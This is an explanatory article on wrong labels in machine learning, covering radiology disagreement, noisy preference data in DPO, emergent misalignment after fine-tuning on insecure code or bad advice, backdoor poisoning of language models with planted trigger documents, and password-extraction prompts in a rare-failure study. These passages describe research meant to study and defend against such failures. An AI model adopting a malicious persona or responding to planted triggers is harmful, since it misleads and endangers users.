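Labels can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. Two competent radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow because the image doesn't contain enough information to decide. *Rep-GLS* (2025) argues that such disagreement often carries useful information about diagnostic uncertainty, and criticises methods that treat it as random noise. By contrast, a text tool that confuses two meanings of "emphysema" makes an error that anyone who looks at the image can correct. Experiments can vary errors and uncertain labels separately. In *GreenRFM* (2026), one test flips confirmed labels, while others leave those unchanged and assign uncertain labels to one class or the other.

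In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how disagreement among radiologists affects test scores. They took the CheXpert images that five radiologists had labelled and compared the majority label with the labels of three other radiologists. When the five were unanimous, the others matched them 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the others matched the majority only 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. A score against majority labels is therefore a poor measure of a model's skill on disputed cases, where a doctor or model that correctly sees what the majority missed is marked wrong.

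Majority voting can also remove positive readings from the training data. If two of five radiologists see atelectasis in an image and three don't, the final label is negative and doesn't record the disagreement. Determining whether the two were right would require evidence independent of the votes, such as a CT scan or the patient's later course.

A calculation shows when voting would remove correct readings. Suppose a finding is really there, and each reader independently has the same chance of seeing it:

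| Chance that one reader sees it | Majority of five records it | At least one of five sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 20% | 6% | 67% |

As with half-hidden pedestrians, majority voting makes a missed finding more likely when most readers would miss it. If each reader has a 20% chance of recognising the disease, a panel of five is less than a third as likely to record it as a single reader. Voting therefore tends to erase rare correct samples, such as an early tumour that only a subspecialist would recognise.

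Accepting any single positive reading would cause too many false alarms. If five readers each wrongly report a finding in 5% of healthy patients, independently of one another, at least one will do so in 23% of these patients, and a majority in about 0.1%. Dataset builders can instead keep all five votes. If two of the five readers report a finding, the network can train on a label of 0.4, which records their disagreement but is still too low if the disease is present. Where missing the disease would be serious, even one positive reading is a reason to look for a later scan or a biopsy result before adding the image to the training set as healthy.

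## Wrong examples in the training of language models

An X-ray dataset stores a diagnosis with each image, so a radiologist can check the diagnosis against the image. The text used to train a language model has no such separate labels, and what counts as a wrong label depends on the stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The label at each position is the token that the author wrote. If a web page claims that antibiotics cure flu, "flu" is a wrong label, and it changes the weights in the same way as a wrong label in an image classifier. Text can also teach a model something unwanted without containing a false statement, as with a murderer's speech in a novel.

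In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of requests and answers, and a wrong answer is a mislabelled sample. Many developers then add preference training, in which a person or another model compares two answers and records which is better. The sample is mislabelled if they choose the worse answer.

### How a reversed preference changes the pull

Suppose answer A is better than answer B. A reward model, which developers train to score answers, gives them scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. With $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A is

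$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

The loss is $-\log p$ if the annotator recorded A and $-\log(1-p)$ if the annotator recorded B. The slopes with respect to $\Delta$ are $p - 1$ and $p$ respectively, as with cross-entropy in an image classifier. If $p$ is 0.9 and the correct label is A, mislabelling the example as B therefore produces a slope nine times as large as the correct label would, with the opposite sign.

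Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. It uses

$$\Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

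If annotators reverse a share $\eta$ of their labels at random, the average slope is $p - (1-\eta)$, so training settles at $p = 1-\eta$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this for both methods in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.5. The trained model then picks A over B 99.7% of the time when 5% of labels are reversed, 94% when 20% are and 69% when 40% are. As with symmetric noise in a classifier, random reversals below 50% don't change which answer the model prefers.

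*ROPO* (2024) points out that class-dependent noise is the same as symmetric noise in preference data, because swapping the order of the two answers also swaps the label. But the noise rate can depend on the pair of answers. If most annotators prefer a confident answer with the wrong drug dose to a hesitant one with the right dose, the model learns to give the wrong dose.

### How noisy preferences are

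*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects measurements of how often recorded preferences differ from reference judgements, such as those of experts.

| Source of the preference | Task | Share that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | General questions (MT-Bench) | 19% to 37% |
| AI judges | General questions (MT-Bench) | 15% to 34% |
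| AI judges | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | About 41% |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21% to 27% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36% to 37% |

These figures measure disagreement, which can be higher than the error rate. If two annotators each make independent mistakes on 15% of pairs, they disagree on about 26%. Also, in some pairs neither answer is better.

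To measure the effect of noise, Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, which made the resulting preferences correct by definition. They then reversed between 5% and 50% of these preferences and trained a smaller language model on them with DPO. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's.

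Adding ten percentage points of noise to the preferences lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only when the preferences were completely random. Filtering out low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of noise, but stronger regularisation didn't help.

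Gao and colleagues found similar harm from random reversals, from mistakes concentrated on pairs of similar quality, and from random errors in the scores. Unlike consistent human mistakes, these errors don't favour one particular kind of bad answer.

Wang and colleagues used real preference data and reversed additional labels. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with GPT-5 as the judge. UDPO is their corrected version of DPO.

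| Additional labels reversed | DPO, dialogue | UDPO, dialogue | DPO, summaries | UDPO, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 72.2% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 64.6% | 85.3% |
| 40% | 69.8% | 85.6% | 56.1% | 77.2% |

The first row also contains noise. If 25% of the original labels were already wrong, the three rows would have total noise rates of 25%, 35% and 45%. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar decline on another measure, accuracy at identifying the preferred answer, which fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of reversed labels rose to 40%. Label smoothing barely changed this.

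UDPO replaces the loss with

$$-\log \frac{e^\Delta + a}{e^\Delta + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\Delta$ now favours the recorded answer and $\eta$ is the assumed noise rate. At an assumed 20%, a pair whose recorded winner has a predicted probability of 1% pulls with a strength of 0.029 instead of 0.99. As with robust losses for images, a correct preference that the model confidently contradicts loses just as much influence as a reversed one.

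Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the noise rate is safe, but they assume that all annotators would agree without noise. With an assumed rate of 40%, the loss pushes the model towards certainty whenever more than 60% of annotators choose the same answer. So if a third of doctors have good reasons to prefer the other answer, the model doesn't learn that there is any doubt.

Win rates are also averages, so a model could win 90% of comparisons and still recommend a dangerous dose once in a thousand answers.

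### Narrow wrong answers and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when users in the examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

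Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with ordinary bad advice. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers didn't. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

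The team tested each model on 44 questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, counting them as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent or supported illegal or unethical acts, and the team checked a sample by hand. Many other studies use a looser rule, described in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026). A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and answers that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence count as misaligned.

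Later work has found the effect in other models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Low rates of misaligned answers are harder to interpret. *Position*, a 2026 critique of the evidence in misalignment research, reports rates of 4.5% and 5.9% after fine-tuning on two datasets without malicious content, one of them about a preference for scatological material. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on insecure code. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's safety training. This weakening can't easily explain a rate of 40.7%, or the difference between correct and wrong answers in the OpenAI experiments.

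### Why the errors spread

The OpenAI team looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

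Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Making a malicious or sarcastic character more likely raises the probability of thousands of wrong answers at once, so it lowers the training loss efficiently, but it also changes the model's answers to unrelated questions. The wrong answers all push the model in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as random label errors can.

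*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This doesn't by itself show that removing such documents would prevent the misalignment.

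### How much bad data it takes

The OpenAI team also mixed correct and wrong answers in training sets of 6,000. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. With 5% wrong answers, the toxic persona feature was more active even though the misalignment score was still zero.

These percentages aren't general safety limits. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the samples were insecure code. When told to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Models trained on mixtures with only 5% insecure code also gave misaligned answers under this instruction.

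The same pattern appeared with a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o trained on them gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The bad data therefore affected answers only in contexts that resembled it, much as the image classifiers made mistakes only on cats.

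Mixing in good data doesn't always remove even the misalignment that standard tests detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated conversations to training data containing bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly at most. The amount of misalignment depended much more on the subject of the bad advice.

### How far correct data reverses the effect

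Training on correct answers can quickly reverse the broad misbehaviour. The OpenAI team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 samples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps.

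The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on an unrelated subject seems mainly to stop the misbehaviour from spreading, while leaving more of the original fault in place.

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) found a similar order when it diluted harmful fine-tuning by merging the resulting weight changes with those from harmless training. Broad misalignment disappeared before the narrow harmful behaviour, so a developer who tests only for broad misalignment could approve a model that still gives the bad medical advice it learned.

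Dubiński and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the coding instruction was present, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which was a large improvement but still about ten times the rate without the instruction. They also trained models on the earlier control data, in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching. The GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing material for a class, though GPT-4o showed little effect.

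A developer who knows where the bad samples came from can test the model in similar contexts. Accidental errors are harder to test for, because nobody has listed the contexts in which they occur.

### Planted documents

Attackers may also add false or harmful text to training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations tested whether attacks on larger models require more of this text. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included planted documents. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

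About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. In fine-tuning experiments, where the phrase made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of planted samples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In one test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

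A likely explanation is that clean text doesn't contain the phrase, so training on it doesn't correct the model's response. Similarly, in the earlier linear example, adding more examples of visible pedestrians didn't reduce the effect of one wrong label. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack that adds medical falsehoods to training data. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors, although they did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions increased by 4.8%. Checking the outputs against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of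 the harmful ones, but nearly one in five flagged outputs was a false alarm.

### Why accidental errors behave differently

When training data contains an accidental falsehood, it usually also contains correct statements on the same subject. If 250 pages make a false claim about a common drug and 24,750 make the correct one, a model that averages them gives the false claim a probability of 1%. But an attacker can plant 250 documents that all attach the same response to a phrase found nowhere else, so the training data contains no other response to that phrase.

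Accidental errors can still be consistent where text is scarce. If 40 web pages copy the same wrong dose for a rare drug and only ten give the right one, 80% of the evidence is wrong. These 40 pages could do more harm than thousands of scattered mistakes, so the count of 250 can't serve as the threshold at which accidental errors become harmful.

The fine-tuning experiments have a similar limitation, because most of their wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong. Human mistakes vary more and appear alongside competent answers. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

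### Classifiers that screen harmful requests

Many developers use a separate classifier to block harmful requests or answers. Its two kinds of error have different consequences, because letting harmful content through may help someone cause harm, while blocking harmless content denies a user legitimate help.

Safety labels contain errors in both directions. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that annotators of HarmBench, a widely used test set, often missed violations disguised by a professional persona. In BeaverTails, another dataset, some harmless exchanges were labelled unsafe because they touched on a sensitive topic. One answer labelled safe was an invented news story accusing a member of the US Congress of bribery, money laundering and buying illegal weapons. The researchers corrected the labels according to a written policy, and a different policy could justify some of the original labels.

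*GLiGuard* (2026) examined some of its classifier's errors on five benchmarks and concluded that a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels, and that the true rate of false alarms was lower than the benchmarks suggested. The classifier's developers have an interest in that conclusion, so an independent review would be stronger evidence. Some false alarms were real mistakes, such as flagging a harmless figurative use of "burn it down".

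The formula for noisy probabilities shows how these errors could affect decisions. Suppose letting a harmful request through is 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, so the classifier should block a request when the probability of harm exceeds 5%. If annotators wrongly mark 8% of harmless questions about a sensitive topic as unsafe, a classifier that averages the labels gives each of these questions at least an 8% probability of harm and blocks them all. If annotators also miss 70% of harmful requests disguised as professional ones, the classifier blocks requests of that kind only when the true probability of harm exceeds 16.7%. As with half-hidden pedestrians, no single threshold corrects both errors.

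Developers could measure the effect of mislabelled examples by correcting the labels, retraining the same classifier, and counting misses and false refusals separately for each kind of request.

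## Proving a low failure rate when test labels are wrong

Engineers estimate how often a system fails by comparing its answers with the labels in a test set. If the system makes fewer mistakes than the annotators did, most of the mismatches are the annotators' mistakes.

### Failures hidden among label errors

Suppose a pedestrian detector gives the wrong answer for one image in 10,000, and 3% of the test labels are wrong. A set of 100,000 images then contains about 10 failures and 3,000 wrong labels. With two classes and independent mistakes, the share of images on which the detector and the label disagree is

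$$d = e + (1-2e)\,f$$

where $f$ is the failure rate and $e$ is the share of wrong labels. Here $d$ is 3.009%. A perfect detector would score 3%, and one that fails ten times as often would score 3.094%.

Subtracting the 3% doesn't solve the problem, because the number of wrong labels in a set of this size typically varies by about 54 through chance, more than five times the number of failures. To estimate $e$ with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, someone would have to check about 2.9 million labels. Counting failures on correctly labelled images would require checking far fewer.

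### How many trials a claim needs

Even with perfect labels, a low failure rate takes many trials to establish. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. Taking logarithms gives

$$n \log(1-p) = \log 0.05 \approx -3$$

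For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Wrong labels among them at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 90,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 90 million |

At one image per second, 3 billion trials would take 95 years. Bounding the failure rate at one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 if there is one real failure. A count of failures also leaves the true rate uncertain. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports one direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 outputs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 16 in 100,000.

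The rule requires independent trials that resemble the cases the network will handle in use. At 30 frames per second, 30,000 video frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving and may repeatedly show the same few pedestrians.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures. After 30,000 clean trials, an engineer still can't rule out 1,000 failures in 10 million uses. The paper also found that the gaps between language models changed with the definition of failure, for example when gibberish counted as a failure.

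### Rechecking only the disagreements

An engineer can save work by rechecking only the images on which the system and the label disagree. In a test of 30,000 images with 3% wrong labels, that is about 900. The check removes most of the apparent failures that label errors cause, but it misses every image that the system and the annotator got wrong in the same way.

If annotators and the system made mistakes independently, this would hardly matter, because annotators would have mislabelled only 3% of the system's failures. But people and networks often struggle with the same images. If annotators overlooked 6 of the 10 pedestrians that the system missed, rechecking would find only the other 4. The engineer would then report a failure rate of 4 in 100,000 instead of 10.

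Rechecking only the test cases where a system disagrees with the label can lower its measured failure rate but never raise it. An engineer who does this for only one of two systems therefore biases the comparison in that system's favour.

Finding the hidden failures by random checks takes a lot of work. To show that they occur in fewer than 6 of 100,000 images, someone would have to check 50,000 randomly chosen images on which the model and the label agree, and find no failures. Choosing images by their content is more efficient, as it is with training labels. Engineers can also compare the labels with lidar data.

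The people who recheck test labels shouldn't see the system's answer. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested class for kitchen objects in COCO, a general image collection, that class's average share of their votes rose by 16.8 percentage points.

### Audits of test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used test sets. They used confident learning to pick suspect labels and paid crowd workers to check them. At least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% were wrong in ImageNet's validation set. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the method hadn't flagged.

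They also showed that wrong labels can change which model looks better. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the smaller network ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just 6%. A larger network can score higher on the original labels partly because it reproduces the annotators' systematic mistakes more closely.

Penquitt and colleagues' relabelling of KITTI, described in the section on driving data, changed the ranking of six detectors. On the original labels, RT-DETR came first and Grounding DINO fourth. On the new labels, Grounding DINO came first and RT-DETR second. On Cityscapes, RT-DETR fell from first to third and Grounding DINO rose from fourth to second, although the top four had been within four points of each other on the original labels.

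Penquitt and colleagues nevertheless describe the rankings as largely stable. This fits COCO and Pascal VOC, another general image collection, where Grounding DINO stayed first and only adjacent detectors swapped places. It doesn't fit KITTI, though part of the change there probably comes from different labelling rules. The two driving datasets matter most to an engineer choosing a detector for a car, and on both the new labels changed which detector ranked first.

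### From a safety target to a permitted error

An engineer needs to know how accurate a network has to be before deciding how large and how clean the test set must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the required accuracy for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system uses a neural network to detect the sign in camera images.

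The safety assessment allows missed signs to cause a failure at most 4 times in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation, since an average flight is assumed to meet two signs. The system has 12 images in which to find a sign, and confirms it if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has an independent probability $p$ of a miss, the probability of failure is

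$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals the target of 0.0002 when $p$ is about 0.124, so the network can miss the sign in one image out of eight while the whole system misses only one sign in 5,000. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the calculated failure rate to about 1 in 20,000.

The result depends heavily on errors being independent from one image to the next, which Pai acknowledges isn't true of successive video frames. Suppose glare affects 1% of taxi operations and makes the network miss the sign in 90% of images, while in all other operations it misses the sign in 9%. The average miss rate is 9.8%, which meets the requirement. But the system fails in nearly every operation with glare, so its overall failure rate is about 1%, or 50 times the target.

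Pai replies that the formula is only for setting requirements and that engineers have to verify the system on realistic, correlated data. This is reasonable as long as they also test the system against the system-level target. That test would need 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign, according to the rule of three over $n$. The average miss rate per image can't replace it, as the glare example shows.

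For the per-image rate, Pai calculates a sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value:

$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \log \frac{2}{\delta}$$

The test needs 26,393 independent samples if the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.012 (half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1) and the chance $\delta$ of exceeding it is 0.1%.

This calculation assumes correct labels. Suppose the network's true miss rate is 0.1, but 3% of the images labelled as showing a sign don't show one. If the network correctly finds nothing in them, the test counts each as a miss. The measured rate is then $0.97 \times 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.127$, so a network that meets the requirement appears to fail it. Now suppose annotators overlooked 3% of the signs and the network misses all of those too. A network with a true miss rate of 0.127 would then have a measured rate of 0.1 and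 appear to pass.

### The distance from usual accuracy

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of one in a billion, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The 3% error rate on ImageNet is 30 million times higher than that baseline. The report concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone can't close this gap, so engineers have to design systems that are safer than their individual components.

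The comparison is only a rough guide. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper that counts an answer as correct if the labelled class is among the network's five best guesses. ImageNet's label errors also make any error rate of a few percent uncertain. And one in a billion isn't the target for every system. The National Academies explain that requirements are much stricter for an aircraft's flight controls than for traffic lights. In Pai's example, a missing alert is classed as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in 1,000 flight hours.

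Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee behind the report, says in Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. Varshney makes a similar point.

### Expert labels and separate tests for critical cases

Repeated labelling can reduce test-label errors, but verifying a very low failure rate requires many labels per image. If each annotator independently mislabels 3% of images, the majority of five is wrong on about 2.6 images in 10,000, which is still more than the one failure in 10,000 that the engineer wants to measure. With seven annotators, the majority's error rate falls to about 0.3 in 10,000. Real annotators' mistakes are correlated, so the true error rates would be higher.

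Testing critical cases separately reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose a person crawls across the road in one of every 100,000 situations. If the system detects the person in all 3,000 independent test cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for crawling people is one in 1,000. Such misses then occur in at most one of every 100 million situations. Establishing the same bound with randomly chosen situations would take 300 million trials.

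Experts can label 3,000 cases several times each, but not 300 million. The engineer still has to know how common the critical case is and test every other kind of case that could contribute failures. A separate test also can't cover a group that nobody has identified, as with the patients without a chest drain until the radiologist noticed that group.

### Independent backups

A backup can make a system much safer than either of its parts. If a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. But if the lidar detector also misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the camera detector misses, both fail for one pedestrian in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often.

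Wrong training labels can cause such shared failures. If annotators miss half-hidden pedestrians when they draw boxes on camera images, and engineers use those boxes to train both the camera and lidar detectors, both learn to ignore such pedestrians. A simple rule that brakes for any solid object at a measured distance doesn't depend on those labels, though it may brake more often for harmless objects.

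Testing the two detectors separately can't establish that they fail independently, and directly verifying a joint miss rate of one in 100 million would take 300 million trials. A safety argument that multiplies two failure rates therefore needs other evidence that the failures are independent, such as tests in which both detectors face the same people in fog, at night or in unusual postures.

### Abstention

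A system can also avoid relying on uncertain predictions. In Frueh's article, a car slows down and takes more images when its network's uncertainty is high. Dietterich adds that the system should detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup.

Suppose a system makes 10 failures in 100,000 cases, and 8 of them are among the 1,000 cases about which it is least certain. If it abstains on those 1,000, only 2 failures remain in 99,000 cases, so the failure rate falls by about four fifths. But if 3% of test labels are wrong, among the uncertain cases and the rest alike, the measured error falls only from about 3.01% to 3.00%, and an engineer can hardly see the improvement without correct labels.

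Abstention doesn't help with confident mistakes. A network that has learned from consistently wrong labels may give a half-hidden pedestrian a very low probability and report little uncertainty. The National Academies therefore call for networks that can also detect when an input lies outside what they were trained to handle. Such detection may still miss the half-hidden pedestrian, because the training set may contain many similar images, all wrongly labelled.

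The action a system takes when it abstains must be safe. A car can usually slow down, and a diagnostic system can refer a scan to a radiologist. But if the system abstains too often, drivers may switch it off and radiologists may fall behind.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Some researchers try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A method published by Jones and colleagues in 2025 gives each input a risk score for how close the system comes to failing on it. For a language model, the score can be

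$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a harmful reply. If $S(\tau)$ is the share of inputs with a score above $\tau$, the method assumes that for the highest scores

$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

It fits this line to the highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer inputs, so the test need not contain any harmful replies. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 scores above $-3$ (a harmful-reply probability of about 2 in a billion) and one in 1,000 scores above $-2.5$ (about 5 in a million). The forecast is then that one prompt in a million scores above $-1$ (about 7%).

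The forecast is too low if real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real prompts that a dataset marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven language models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. This result qualifies the claim in an earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, that the method's built-in bias is typically to overestimate risk.

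Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model to make its highest risks easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents the inputs the model will receive in use. They forecast the highest risks in the large set from the small one, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error.

They tried this on a language model instructed never to reveal a password. Prompts optimised to extract it made up 0.32% of the data, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with this method reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to lower its risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a navigation task with rare traps, the two approaches reduced the error by similar factors,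 14 and 15.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a version of the password experiment without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method avoids this by using a sample's gradient only when following it would lower that sample's risk score.

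The largest trained model had 8 billion weights, and most of the tasks were artificial. Training also needs many inputs of the rare kind, so it offers little protection against dangers that nobody has sampled. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* instead extrapolates from model versions that fail more often. Its estimates become less certain the further it extrapolates, and its plotted error bands don't account for the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

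Neither the password probability nor the offensive-word probability depends on human labels. If an engineer instead used the loss on labelled test images as the risk score, many of the highest scores would come from mislabelled images, so the line would forecast annotators' mistakes as well as the system's.

### What law and standards require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test sets for systems classed as high-risk to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Providers must also manage how they annotate, label and clean the data. The article sets no maximum share of wrong labels.

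These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle-approval law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

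In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Developers who follow it analyse how flaws in a dataset could lead to unsafe behaviour, set requirements for the data and check that the data meet them. Wrong labels are one such flaw, but the specification sets no general limit on them. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

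Developers therefore have to set their own limit on label errors and justify it from the safety target. If the target is one failure in 10,000, a test set with 3% wrong labels is inadequate unless someone corrects those labels and also looks for cases where the system and the annotators made the same mistake.
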